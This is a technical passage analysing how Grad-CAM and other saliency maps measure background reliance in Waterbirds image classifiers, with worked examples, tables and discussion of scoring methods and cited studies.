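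In the signed map for this score, the bird's cell is −4 and each water cell is $2w$. Grad-CAM for "waterbird" keeps the positive cells, and Grad-CAM for "landbird" reverses all the signs before doing the same. The table shows where each heatmap is positive for several values of $w$. The last column, calculated without Grad-CAM's cut at zero, gives the background's contribution as a share of the summed absolute sizes of the bird and background contributions.

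| Weight on water | Background's contribution | Score | Predicted class | Heat, predicted class | Heat, true class | Background's share, signed map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.50 | +0.50 | Waterbird | All background | All bird | 60% |
| 0.7 | 1.05 | +0.05 | Waterbird | All background | All bird | 51% |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | −0.10 | Landbird | All bird | All bird | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | Landbird | All bird | All bird | 43% |
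| 0 | 0 | −1.00 | Landbird | All bird | All bird | 0% |

The predicted-class map switches from all background to all bird when $w$ falls below two thirds. Lowering $w$ from 0.7 to 0.6 therefore reverses the map, although the background's contribution falls by only a seventh. Lowering it further to 0 removes that contribution entirely without changing the map. The true-class map is on the bird throughout, even when the water determines the prediction. Neither map shows that the background's contribution halved.

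A real network has 49 cells and thousands of channels, and most of its maps will not flip as completely. The example isolates three choices that affect every Grad-CAM comparison: which class to explain, whether to keep negative values, and how to rescale each image.

### The choice of explained class

On a conflicting image, such as a landbird on water, the background supports one class and the bird the other. If robust training corrects the classifier's answer, the predicted-class map shows evidence for "waterbird" before that training and evidence for "landbird" after it. Some heat is then almost certain to move from the water to the bird. The same happens in a gallery that pairs an ERM model's mistake with a robust model's correct answer, if the maps explain the predicted class.

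The heat can move even when the model's reliance on the background does not change. Seo and Han improved the worst-group accuracy of ERM models by moving the decision threshold. In the example with $w = 1$, subtracting 0.6 from the score changes the answer to "landbird" and moves all the heat to the bird, although the background still contributes 1.5.

Always explaining the true class prevents the jump, but it can make an ERM model look as though it relied only on the bird. When the bird and background conflict, the background counts against the true class, so Grad-CAM removes its contribution, however large.

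A two-class network also has a smaller ambiguity. Adding the same number to a channel's weight for both classes shifts both logits equally, which changes both Grad-CAM maps but no prediction or probability. The usual cross-entropy loss changes the two classes' weights by equal and opposite amounts, so the part they share should mostly come from the starting weights. Explaining the difference between the two logits, as the example does, removes the ambiguity. It also makes ERM models with two logits comparable to a refitted logistic regression, which has only one.

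### Which class Attention-IoU explains

Attention-IoU provided the strongest evidence that Grad-CAM responds to the Waterbirds shortcut, so it matters which class the maps in that paper explain. Serianni and colleagues do not state this outright for Waterbirds, but two passages suggest that they explained the predicted class.

The first passage is about their models of celebrity faces, which have a single logit $s$ per attribute. A positive $s$ means the attribute is present, and a negative $s$ means it is absent. They take the gradient of $|s|$ and explain in an appendix that this is equivalent to explaining the predicted class in a model with two logits, as the Waterbirds models have. In the other passage, they suggest that inconsistent labels for wavy hair may have made the heat maps for that attribute less useful, because Grad-CAM uses the predicted label.

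If the Waterbirds maps explain the predicted class, rising error rates could cause part of the fall in the bird-mask score. Each time the classifier newly gets a conflicting image wrong, the map shows evidence for the wrong class instead of the true one, and that evidence will often lie on the background.

A rough calculation limits how much of the fall in the average score this can explain. At a training correlation of 50%, the models misclassify at most about 19% of any group. At 100%, they misclassify up to 79% of each minority group, or about 40% of all test images if errors on matching images are rare. If the overall error rate rises by 30 points and misclassified images score 0.4 lower than correctly classified ones, the average score falls by 0.12, two fifths of the 0.30 fall that Serianni and colleagues report. To explain the whole fall, the error rate would have to rise by 40 points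 and misclassified images would have to score 0.75 lower. Because scores range from 0 to 1, this is possible only if misclassified images have almost no heat on the bird.

Classification errors therefore probably explain some of the result, but not all of it. The part they explain is valid, since the saliency map should highlight the lake when a model calls a landbird a waterbird because of it. But that part largely repeats what the accuracy figures already show. Computing scores separately for correctly and incorrectly classified images would show how much of the result remains once errors are excluded.

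### Negative values and rescaling

Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values to zero to locate the object that belongs to a class. They reasoned that negative cells probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted too much and located objects less well. Removing negative values makes sense for finding a cat in a picture that also contains a dog, but it works poorly for measuring reliance, because evidence against a class affects the answer as much as evidence for it.

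Grad-CAM's removal of negative values can also leave heat on a background that has no net effect. Suppose a robust model's map for the true class has three water cells with values of +2, −1 and −1, which sum to zero, and one bird cell with a value of +4. Grad-CAM removes the two negative cells and keeps the +2, so a third of the remaining heat lies on the background. If robust training balanced scenery features against each other in this way, the map would still show heat on the background and would understate the effect of the training.

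On matching images, bird and background support the same class, so the cut distorts the map less. If a waterbird whose channel counts for "waterbird" with weight +1 replaces the landbird in the example, all four cells are positive, and Grad-CAM shows a gradual change. Halving $w$ from 1 to 0.5 halves the background's contribution but reduces its share of the heat by only 29%, from 60% to 43%. The predicted class stays the same.

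That mismatch comes from rescaling. Attention-IoU divides each map by its total, which makes models with different logit scales comparable but keeps only each region's share of the heat, not the amount. An image with almost no evidence for the explained class therefore counts as much in the average as one with a great deal.

Many plotting tools instead divide each map by its highest value, which can make a change appear in the wrong place. Suppose a waterbird's cell has the value 2 and each water cell has the value 4, so the water cells appear at full brightness and the bird at half. Halving the weight on water brings all four cells to 2, and after rescaling they all appear at full brightness. The water looks unchanged and the bird seems to have become more important, although only the weight on the water changed. Zhou and colleagues' encoder maps are rescaled in a similar way, by clipping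 the highest 0.05% of values and then stretching the rest to run from 0 to 1.

### Signed maps

A map that keeps both positive and negative values avoids the jump between classes. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) includes such maps for Waterbirds. Red patches count toward "landbird" and green patches toward "waterbird", so one map shows the evidence for both classes, and its colours mean the same thing whichever class the model predicts.

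Joint subspace estimation (JSE) removes background information from a trained network's features. It fits two linear classifiers at once, one for the background and one for the bird, and requires their directions in feature space to be perpendicular. JSE repeats this to find a set of background directions, projects them out of the features, and refits the last layer on what remains. Older methods, such as iterative null-space projection (INLP), look only for background directions. Because bird and background are correlated in the training data, INLP can also remove bird information.

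All the methods in the comparison start from the same fine-tuned ResNet-50. Holstege and colleagues first compress its 2,048 features to 300 with a linear method, principal component analysis. Every later step is linear too, so the steps combine into a single weight per channel:

$$\tilde{w} = P\,(I - VV^\top)\,u.$$

Here $P$ is the compression matrix, the columns of $V$ are the background directions, and $u$ is the vector of refitted weights. The Grad-CAM derivation applies with $\tilde{w}$ in place of $w$. The channel activations are the same for every method, so the maps differ only because the weights differ.

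Holstege and colleagues randomly selected three images from each of the four groups and used models trained at 90% correlation. They report that the JSE model does not use the background in any of the four groups, while the models trained with ERM and the other removal methods do.

One of the signed maps shows that water counts as evidence for "landbird" after INLP. The model classifies a waterbird on water as a landbird, and the map attributes this to the water. An ordinary predicted-class map would also have highlighted the water, but a reader would probably have taken this for the usual shortcut of treating water as evidence for "waterbird", which would have given the right answer here.

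The accuracies fit this reading. INLP and two similar methods did much worse on images from groups common in training, such as landbirds on land, than on images from the minority groups. A classifier that had learned the shortcut backwards would show this pattern. Agreement between the signs in a map and an independent pattern of errors is better evidence than a map that highlights a plausible region, though the agreement here rests on very few images.

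Holstege and colleagues publish the colours but no totals. Since the signed map adds up exactly, one could estimate the background's contribution to a single image by adding the cells outside the bird mask:

$$B = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{(i,j)\,\notin\,\text{bird}} M_{ij}.$$

In the worked example, $B$ correctly falls from 1.5 to 0.75. In a real network, zero activation does not mean "no scenery", and a channel that responds equally to every background adds the same constant to $B$ for all of them. The difference in $B$ between a water scene and a land scene behind the same bird would cancel this constant. Researchers could also compare that difference directly with the change in the logit when the scene is swapped, because both would be in the same units. The estimate assumes that a cell's values depend mainly on what is in that part of the image.

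Holstege and colleagues also produced suitable models for such a comparison by applying several robust training methods to the last layer alone, at several levels of correlation. At the standard 95% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 85.1% for group DRO, 86.4% for group reweighting, 83.3% for JSE and 62.7% for Just Train Twice. Because these classifiers share their features, any difference between their signed maps must come from the last layer. The published comparison covers only their accuracies.

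### Whether single channels separate bird from background

The worked example has one channel for the bird and one for water. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, tested how closely real networks resemble it. They used integrated gradients to make a separate saliency map for each feature, which in a ResNet-50 is the average of one channel. To score each feature, they subtracted the average absolute heat on background pixels from the average on bird pixels, then averaged the difference over the training images. A high score means the feature responds mainly to birds.

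To test the scores, they kept only the highest-scoring features and trained a linear classifier on them, using the ordinary, correlated training set. If the scores are right, the classifier should have less background information to exploit. They repeated the test after a random rotation, which mixes all the features without losing any information. They also used background labels to train a linear autoencoder that recombines the features into a bird part, a background part and a remainder.

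| Features from a pretrained ResNet-50 | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 | 83.1% | 60.2% |
| 100 with the highest bird scores | 88.0% | 67.7% |
| 300 with the highest bird scores, after random rotation | 81.4% | 55.8% |
| Bird part of the recombined features | 91.2% | 78.7% |
| Same, reduced to 20 principal components | 93.9% | 81.7% |
| All 2,048, classifier trained on balanced backgrounds | 92.3% | 82.9% |

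The last row is Darbinyan and colleagues' estimate of the best a linear classifier could do. Selecting channels closes a third of the gap to that estimate, and recombining them closes about four fifths. So the individual channels of a ResNet-50 partly separate bird from background, but most of the separation requires combining them. The gain from selection is also some evidence in favour of saliency maps, because integrated gradients identified features whose removal made a classifier more robust. That gain disappeared after rotation.

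Two other papers also find partial separation. *NeuroInspect* (2023) inspected 30 of the 2,048 neurons in a Waterbirds model and found six that responded to water or forest. *Complexity Matters* (2024) counts 135 neurons used to predict the bird, 72 used to predict the background and only six used for both. Removing those six lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 77.9% for the bird and from 82.6% to 81.6% for the background.

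Mixed channels are less of a problem for Grad-CAM than one might expect, because it adds the channels together before anyone looks at the result. Write $A_{ij}$ for the list of all channel values in one cell. If a rotation $R$ mixes the channels and the last-layer weights rotate with them, the signed map does not change:

$$(Rw)^\top (R A_{ij}) = w^\top A_{ij}.$$

A cell's total therefore doesn't depend on whether the network stores "bird" and "water" in separate channels. Mixing them in the same channels matters more for methods that inspect or delete channels one at a time, but it can also affect ordinary Grad-CAM indirectly. When each channel contains some of both, a robust last layer has to combine channels so that their background contributions cancel. The cancellation will be imperfect in individual cells, and setting negative values to zero then leaves only the positive errors on the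 background.

Darbinyan and colleagues used pretrained networks without fine-tuning them on Waterbirds, so an ERM or group DRO model may separate bird and background features more cleanly or less cleanly than these networks did. Selecting features also helped with RegNetY, another convolutional network, but not with DINOv2, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Darbinyan and colleagues suggest that DINOv2's individual features mix bird and background information, and note that its scores varied less than those of ResNet-50. The scores would also vary little if integrated gradients worked badly on DINOv2, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

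Background information in transformers can still be concentrated in a few places. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) breaks the final features into contributions from the network's components, each of which can affect many features. For each model, it selects the ten components most associated with location but not with birds, and replaces their output with its average over the dataset. Worst-group accuracy rose significantly in every model, and average accuracy rose too. The exact division of the logit among grid cells does not apply to many of these networks, because their last layer uses a single summary vector instead of an average over the grid.

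## Whether heat on the bird means the bird was used

The signed map divides a ResNet's logit exactly among the 49 cells of its last convolutional layer. When the map is laid over the photograph, each cell covers one patch, but the network may have computed the cell's values partly from pixels outside that patch, such as the water around a bird. Heat on the bird can therefore carry information about the background, and vice versa.

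### What a single cell depends on

A cell's receptive field is the region of the input image that can affect its value. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its width from the network's layers:

$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i.$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions its filter moves between outputs. The product of the strides is the spacing in pixels between neighbouring positions at that depth, so late layers widen the receptive field most. A 3 × 3 filter adds 2 pixels at full resolution but 64 pixels when the spacing is 32, as at the end of a ResNet-50. The total for ResNet-50 is 483 pixels, more than twice the width of a standard 224-pixel input, so in principle even a corner cell can depend on all or nearly all of the image.

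In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) show that a pixel's influence falls off from the centre of the field roughly as a bell curve, so the effective field is only a fraction of the theoretical one. They also found that the effective field can grow during training, so it may differ between an ERM model and a group DRO model. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) measured the fields by covering small patches of each image, at about 5,000 positions, and recording how the responses changed. The measured fields were much smaller than the theoretical ones, especially in later layers, though these networks were far shallower than a ResNet-50.

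Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, ran a similar test on the 7 × 7 grid of a ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50. They altered a photograph of a bear in 500 small steps to push one cell's values toward zero, and recorded which pixels had changed. Some cells depended mainly on the head or an ear, while others depended on the body and much of the surrounding background. This result comes from one photograph, and the pixels that can push a cell's values toward zero are not necessarily the ones that activated it. Still, it suggests that cells in the same map can differ widely in how much of the image they depend on.

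This matters for comparing models. In an invented example with four models, a waterbird contributes 2 to the "waterbird" logit, and the water behind it contributes 3 or 1.5, depending on the model. In two of the models, two thirds of the water's contribution ends up in the bird's cells. All values are positive, so Grad-CAM keeps them.

| Model | Water's contribution | Part of it in the bird's cells | Background's share of the logit | Background's share of the heat |
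|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | None | 60% | 60% |
| B | 3 | Two thirds | 60% | 20% |
| C | 1.5 | None | 43% | 43% |
| D | 1.5 | Two thirds | 43% | 14% |

Models A and B rely equally on the water, but B's map makes it look much more robust. Model C relies on the water less than B does, yet its map puts twice as much heat there. When two models' maps have the same spread, as with A and C or B and D, the model that relies less on the water at least has less heat on it.

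Last-layer retraining is less exposed to this problem because it leaves each channel's pattern over the grid unchanged, although it can favour channels with wider or narrower patterns. Methods that retrain the layers below, such as group DRO and CFA, can change the patterns.

### Enlarging a 7 × 7 map

Each cell of the grid stands for a square of 32 × 32 pixels, or 2% of the image. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) notes that enlarging such a small map adds artifacts and hides fine detail. Maps from shallower layers have grids of up to 56 × 56 cells, but they are noisier.

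Suppose a small bird exactly fills one cell, and that cell has all the heat. Bilinear interpolation, a common way to enlarge a map, spreads the heat outward so that it fades to zero at the centres of the neighbouring cells. Three quarters of the heat stays within the cell's 32 pixels in each direction, so 9/16, or 56%, stays on the bird. The other 44% moves onto the background, where the original map had none. For a bird that fills a block of 2 × 2 cells with equal heat, 77% stays on the bird.

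Enlarging the map can also shift the heat. With the padding that ResNets normally use, the receptive fields are centred near pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on, but most software draws the cells at about 16, 48 and 80, half a cell further down and to the right.

Attention-IoU avoids enlargement by shrinking the bird mask to the size of the grid. Depending on the software, the shrinking may use only the few pixels nearest each cell's centre, so a thin neck or leg can disappear from the mask. All of these errors affect ERM and robust models alike. They blur differences between maps and limit the share of heat that can fall on a small bird, but they are unlikely to create a difference.

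### Heat on regions the network cannot see

Grad-CAM can also highlight pixels that have no influence on the output. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) showed this in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* with a modified VGG16, an older convolutional network. Its last grid feeds into a dense layer with a separate weight for every channel in every cell. They fixed the weights for the lower 9 of the grid's 14 rows at zero. Cells in the upper rows also draw on pixels below them, so only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, had no influence on the output. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% without the restriction.

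The test images were 100 composites of real photographs and 100 generated pictures, each showing two animals of the same class, one in the visible part and one in the unseen strip. Taimeskhanov and colleagues divided the magnitude of the heat in the strip (the square root of the summed squares) by the magnitude for the whole map. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7% on the composites and 21.6% on the generated pictures. The correct value is zero, and a map with equal heat everywhere would score 49%.

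One method, HiResCAM, did score zero. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, introduced it because Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over the grid. Suppose a channel has the value 1 in two cells, and the last layer gives it a weight of 4 in one cell and 0 in the other. Only the first cell affects the logit, but Grad-CAM averages the weights to 2 and highlights both equally. HiResCAM multiplies each value by its own gradient before adding up the channels:

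$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}.$$

Draelos and Carin compared the methods on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 object classes. For birds, the average distance between the Grad-CAM map and the cells a ResNet-34 variant used was 2.69, the second largest of any class. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class, but only because its formula also defines which cells count as used. Crowd workers judged the Grad-CAM map to be more focused on the bird in 61% of comparisons and the HiResCAM map in 26%, so a map that looks more focused on the bird can be less accurate.

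Neither finding applies to last-layer Grad-CAM on an ordinary ResNet. Average pooling gives a channel the same gradient in every cell, so averaging the gradients changes nothing, and Draelos and Carin prove that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical maps in this case. They removed the pooling from their test networks for this reason. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that Grad-CAM highlights regions a simple untrained network does not use, but they leave ResNets to future work. The objection does apply to maps from earlier ResNet layers.

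HiResCAM scored perfectly, but its maps had a problem that also occurs with ResNets. They were blank over the lower 61% of the image, although only 24% of the image could not affect the output. Pixels in the other 37% could affect it through grid cells higher up. HiResCAM's guarantee that it highlights only locations the model used applies to grid cells, not to the pixels beneath them. This limit also applies to the Waterbirds maps.

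### Feature leakage in input gradients

Input gradients assign a value to every pixel, so they avoid the coarse grid. But they can highlight places where the evidence could have appeared but didn't. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) showed this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* with a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image stacks two blocks in random order: a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and a "null" block with the same square pattern in every image. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and almost no predictions changed when the researchers blanked out the null block. Yet the input gradients of a ResNet-18 highlighted both blocks.

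Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. A gradient measures how much a small change to a pixel would affect the classifier's output, and adding digit-like strokes to the null block would change the output because the digit appears there in other images. When they always put the digit at the top, the heat on the null block disappeared. They also prove that, for a simplified dataset, a very wide network with one hidden layer and the largest possible margin has equally large gradients in every block where the signal can appear and zero gradients in the others.

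Birds in Waterbirds also vary in position, so an input-gradient map could highlight empty water even if the classifier used only the bird. Such a map would understate the effect of group-robust training. Leakage might also help explain why the saliency penalty of Chang and colleagues worked poorly, since it penalizes all gradients outside the bird, including harmless ones. They made their evaluation maps with DeepLIFT-SHAP, which Shah and colleagues did not test.

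They did find leakage in five other methods, including integrated gradients and LRP, the method *ExMap* uses to form its groups. In some ResNet-18 images, LRP highlighted only the null block. Adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to cause errors, largely removed the leakage from input gradients, but group DRO aims for a different kind of robustness.

Grad-CAM was not among the methods tested, and the explanation does not directly apply to it. On a ResNet, a channel's gradient is the same in every cell, so only the activations carry information about location. Empty water gets heat only if it activates a channel that counts toward the explained class. That could still happen if ripples or branches resemble feathers.

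In the same study, networks trained with the digit at the top scored 100% on such images but only about 55% with the digit at the bottom. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the large receptive fields of ResNets, which let a network use the image border to tell where the digit is. This is relevant to Grad-CAM because it means the features computed for an object can depend on more than the object.

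### Location without colour, texture or shape

Serianni and colleagues describe three biased models, whose heat should fall on the whole water scene, on a single object such as a ship, or on the bird. A 7 × 7 grid can separate the first case from the third more easily than it can identify the second, because a small ship may fit inside one cell, and if it is next to the bird, their heat will merge. The third case, in which the classifier misreads an unusual view of the bird, is a more realistic concern in natural photographs than in Waterbirds. It should be rare in Waterbirds because the birds were pasted onto new scenes, so a bird's pose should be unrelated to its background except by chance.

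Even a map with perfect resolution would show only location, not shape, colour or texture. In portraits studied by Serianni and colleagues, for example, the heat maps for "eyeglasses" and "male" overlapped strongly, with a score of 0.86, although predictions of the two attributes were only weakly correlated (0.26). To find out why, they trained separate "male" classifiers on faces with and without glasses. On faces with glasses, the heat was mainly on the mouth instead of the eyes, which suggests that the original "male" classifier had used the eyes rather than the glasses in the same region.

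On Waterbirds, the pasted outline is a possible cue of this kind. Zhang and Günther warn that sharp edges from inserted patches can act as features of some classes. Every Waterbirds image has a pasted edge, so the presence of an edge does not help predict the label. But an imperfect mask may leave a thin fringe of the original photograph around the bird, and for a gull that fringe is often sea or sky. The fringe would still help predict the label in the test set, where the new background is uninformative, so using it could raise worst-group accuracy while the map showed heat on the bird.

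The high accuracy on foreground-only images does not rule this out, because the birds cut out for those images would keep the fringe. A simple test would be to trim a few pixels from the edge of the mask before pasting. If accuracy fell much more than the loss of a little plumage could explain, the classifier probably used the fringe.

### Swapping the scene to separate the explanations

Researchers can check whether heat on the bird carries background information by keeping the bird fixed, replacing the scene, and comparing the change in the map with the change in the logit. On a ResNet, the signed map makes the comparison exact. Let $m$ be the waterbird logit minus the landbird logit, $M$ its signed map with the original scene $s$, and $M'$ the map with the new scene $s'$. Then

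$$m(b,s) - m(b,s') = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{\text{bird cells}} (M_{ij} - M'_{ij}) + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{\text{other cells}} (M_{ij} - M'_{ij}).$$

Only the scene has changed, so the first sum is the part of the background's effect that passes through the bird's cells. For model B in the earlier example, replacing the water with a scene that contributes nothing would lower the score by 3, and 2 of that 3 would come from the bird's cells. The original map alone would have attributed those 2 to the bird.

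| Change in the score | Change in the map | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Mostly in the other cells | The map locates the background's effect correctly |
| Large | Mostly in the bird's cells | Heat on the bird includes background information |
| Small | Small, despite heat on the background | That heat does not depend on which scene is present, and may come from the bird |
| Small | Large changes that cancel out | The features respond to the scene, but it has little net effect |

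When a land background is swapped for water, some of the change in the logit will have nothing to do with land or water, so the comparison needs a baseline, such as swapping one lake for another. Swapping the background has an advantage over removing it, since the new image is another composite of the kind the classifier was trained on. Ordinary Grad-CAM maps can't be used in the equation, because setting negative values to zero and rescaling each map breaks their relationship to the logit.

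### When coarse location is enough

Defenders of the maps can reply that Waterbirds doesn't require fine detail, because the shortcut fills everything outside the bird and a map only has to separate the bird from the rest. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls the step from grid cells to pixels a "huge leap of trust" but accepts it as a rough guide, because convolutional networks preserve location. *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (2014) supports this with an experiment on an early network. The experiment searched a large collection of image patches for those with the most similar features, and the matches resembled the centres of the receptive fields, even though the fields were large.

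This is a good reply when the differences between models are large. Attention-IoU distinguished networks trained at the two extremes of correlation even though its grid is coarse, which would be hard to explain if the grid cells had little relation to the pixels beneath them.

Heat on the bird is weaker evidence when the differences are small, because the background also surrounds the bird. A bird that fills a block of 3 × 3 cells covers 18% of the image, and eight of its nine cells border the background, so even a modest spread between neighbouring cells would mix background into nearly all of them. Cells near the far edges of the image don't touch the bird, so heat there is better evidence that a classifier uses the background than heat on the bird is evidence that it doesn't.

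## Which images and scores are compared

Even a saliency map that correctly locates the background's influence describes only one model on one image. The result of comparing training methods can depend on which images researchers choose and, if the comparison is quantitative, how they turn each map into a number.

### Images chosen by their errors

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) compares Grad-CAM maps of group DRO with those of a stricter version. During training, the stricter version shifts each image's features slightly in the direction that raises the loss, with larger shifts for smaller groups, and applies group DRO to the shifted features. The paper tests it on a modified Waterbirds dataset in which the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl in training and all seabirds at test. Worst-group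 accuracy is 91.7% for group DRO and 93.7% for the stricter version.

The gallery contains only images that group DRO misclassifies and the new method gets right. If the same group is the worst for both methods, the accuracies imply that such images make up between 2% and 8% of that group.

Showing only images that model A gets wrong and model B gets right can make A look much more reliant on the background, even if both models rely on it equally. Suppose that, on images where the background conflicts with the bird, the bird contributes 2 toward the right answer in both models. The background contributes either 1 or 3 toward the wrong answer, with equal probability and independently in each model. Both models then have the same average reliance on the background. A is wrong and B is right only when the background contributes 3 in A and 1 in B, which happens on a quarter of the images. A gallery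 of those images would show A relying on the background three times as much as B, and a gallery of images that only B gets wrong would show the reverse. Two training runs of the same method could produce the same contrast.

The selection also guarantees that the two models predict different classes, and that alone tends to shift the highlighted regions in maps drawn for the predicted class. A fairer gallery would include the images that only the new method gets wrong, along with the size of both sets.

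Even on images chosen to disadvantage group DRO, its saliency maps often highlight a narrow part of the bird and only sometimes highlight areas near the background. This fits the experiment, which changed the bird species but not the scenes, so unfamiliar seabirds are a more likely cause of these errors than reliance on the background. The new method's maps highlight more of the bird, including the wings, beak and feet, but that doesn't necessarily mean the method relies less on the background. Jo and colleagues show that their method acts roughly like a penalty on the loss's sensitivity to the features, which may spread the decision over more of them.

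### Random images

*A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective for Better Feature Learning* (Lehman Pavasovic, Lopez-Paz and colleagues, 2025) shows saliency maps for ten randomly selected images, computed as input gradients for the predicted class. The paper's method, difFOCI, penalizes features that are informative about the background. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 85.7% for ERM and from 76.9% to 87.2% for group DRO. The standard alternative, group DRO with early stopping and a strong weight penalty, reached 86.0%.

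The caption of the paper's main figure describes ERM and group DRO as relying heavily on the background, but the paper does not state how the figure's examples were selected. The random images in the appendix support a weaker claim, that both models' saliency maps highlight the background in some images but not in others.

The appendix prints the random images in two sets of five, and only the second suggests that the heat maps track accuracy. The caption for the first set describes ERM and group DRO alike, although group DRO has much higher worst-group accuracy. In the second set, difFOCI clearly moves the heat for ERM but barely changes it for group DRO, which fits its larger accuracy gain for ERM. Ten images are too few to establish whether the maps track accuracy. If a model's heat is mainly on the background in half of all images, an estimate of that share from ten images has a standard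 error of 16 percentage points.

A small random sample can miss the most important group, waterbirds on land. They make up 11% of the test set, so a random sample of ten test images has a 31% chance of including none. Ten random training images have a 60% chance of including no bird of either type on a mismatched background. Holstege and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing three images from each group.

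Majority-group images are of little use by themselves. In a photo of a waterbird over water, the bird and the scene support the same answer, and ERM and group DRO models nearly always give it. That answer is compatible with a map that highlights either the lake or the bird, so a reader can't use the prediction to check the map. These images become useful once someone has measured the effect of swapping the scene, and they then have the advantage that Grad-CAM's removal of negative values distorts their maps less than those of minority-group images.

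The mix of groups also affects scores for the whole test set. In the main Waterbirds comparison by Chang and colleagues, every model's map score was 4 to 8 points higher on matching images than on conflicting ones. On conflicting images, inpainting and noise backgrounds each changed the score by less than 2 points. Scoring one model on mostly matching images and another on mostly conflicting ones would therefore mainly measure the difference between the images.

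### Scores and their chance levels

Researchers commonly use five scores to compare a map with the bird mask. The simplest is the share of heat on the bird. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) defines it, for a map with values $E_i$, as

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{bird}} E_i}{\sum_i E_i}.$$

The table gives each score's value for a map with equal heat everywhere and a bird that fills 15% of the image.

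| Score | Calculation | Value for equal heat | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | How often the hottest point lies on the bird | 15%, with ties broken at random | All heat except the hottest point |
| Overlap at a threshold | Area shared by the bird and the hot region, divided by their combined area | 0.15 if the whole image passes the threshold | How hot each region is |
| Attention-IoU | Overlap computed from the heat values | 0.41 | Most differences once over half the heat is on the bird |
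| Precision-recall area | How well heat separates bird pixels from background pixels | 15 out of 100 | How much hotter the bird is |
| Share of heat | Heat on the bird divided by all heat | 15% | Where on the bird the heat lies |

None of these scores reflects the total amount of heat, so a model whose bird and background contributions both halve gets the same scores as before. Serianni and colleagues rejected the pointing game and ordinary overlap because both need at least one input with a hard outline, and the researchers also wanted to compare two heat maps with each other.

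If every pixel were equally hot, the bird's share of the heat would equal its share of the image. This is the chance level, and a score means little without it. If the bird fills 15% of the image, a 30% share of the heat is twice chance, and an average bird pixel is 2.4 times as hot as an average background pixel. The same 30% share is exactly chance for a bird that fills 30% of the image and six times chance for one that fills 5%.

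Correcting for chance doesn't change which of two models scores higher on the same images, because both have the same chance level. But it does change how large the difference looks. For a bird with a 15% chance level, a 10-point increase from 20% to 30% triples the excess over chance, from 5 points to 15.

The chance level of Attention-IoU also depends on bird size. If a map spreads heat evenly over the image and the bird covers a fraction $f$ of it, the score is $4f/(1+3f)$, which is 0.17 for a 5% bird and 0.63 for a 30% bird. The chance level of precision-recall area also rises with bird size. The models that Chang and colleagues tested scored between 48 and 62 on Waterbirds but between 5.7 and 9.7 on wildlife-camera photographs. The animals in those photographs are small, so much of the difference probably comes from the lower chance level.

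A baseline of equal heat everywhere is also too easy to beat if birds tend to be near the middle of the frame, because a map that was always hottest in the centre would beat it without containing any information about the model. Scoring each map against the mask of a different image gives a stricter baseline.

A higher score doesn't always mean a better map. *ExSum* (2022) points out that when a test compares maps with human expectations, a correct map should score low if the model uses the green background. On Waterbirds, a correct map has a low bird score for a model that relies on the scene and a higher one for a model that doesn't.

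### OSCAR: comparing how models rank regions

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares models without using masks. Its method, OSCAR, needs three models: the model under test, a reference model trained on balanced data, and a model that predicts the suspected shortcut, such as gender in a hair-colour task. On Waterbirds, the third model would classify scenes as land or water.

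For each image and model, OSCAR divides the heat map into regions and ranks them from hottest to coolest. A model's profile is the median rank of each region over all test images. OSCAR then calculates how closely the tested model's profile follows the shortcut model's, after removing what the reference model's profile explains. This partial correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and a high value suggests that the tested model uses the shortcut.

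In one CelebA experiment by Achara and colleagues, only 50 of 10,000 training portraits broke the link between blond hair and gender, and the partial correlation for a ResNet-50 was about 0.96. The correlation fell as they added more such portraits, and eventually became negative. A linear classifier could identify gender from the network's features almost equally well throughout, with an AUC of 0.98 at the start and 0.97 for the balanced model. The maps therefore reflected a change that a test of the features' content would have missed. This is relevant to Waterbirds because robust models there also keep background information in their features.

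To check whether the regions also affected the model's behavior, the researchers reweighted the cells of the last convolutional grid at test time, according to how much each region had contributed to the partial correlations. This raised the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 20.8% to 74.8%, while shuffling the same weights to other locations gave an average of 21.1%. The shuffled comparison makes this better evidence for heat maps than results from a method like MaskTune without a comparison to random masking. A second network improved less, from 17.2% to 38.0%, and reached 27.1% with shuffled weights. On chest X-rays, one network gained 4 points and the other lost 1.

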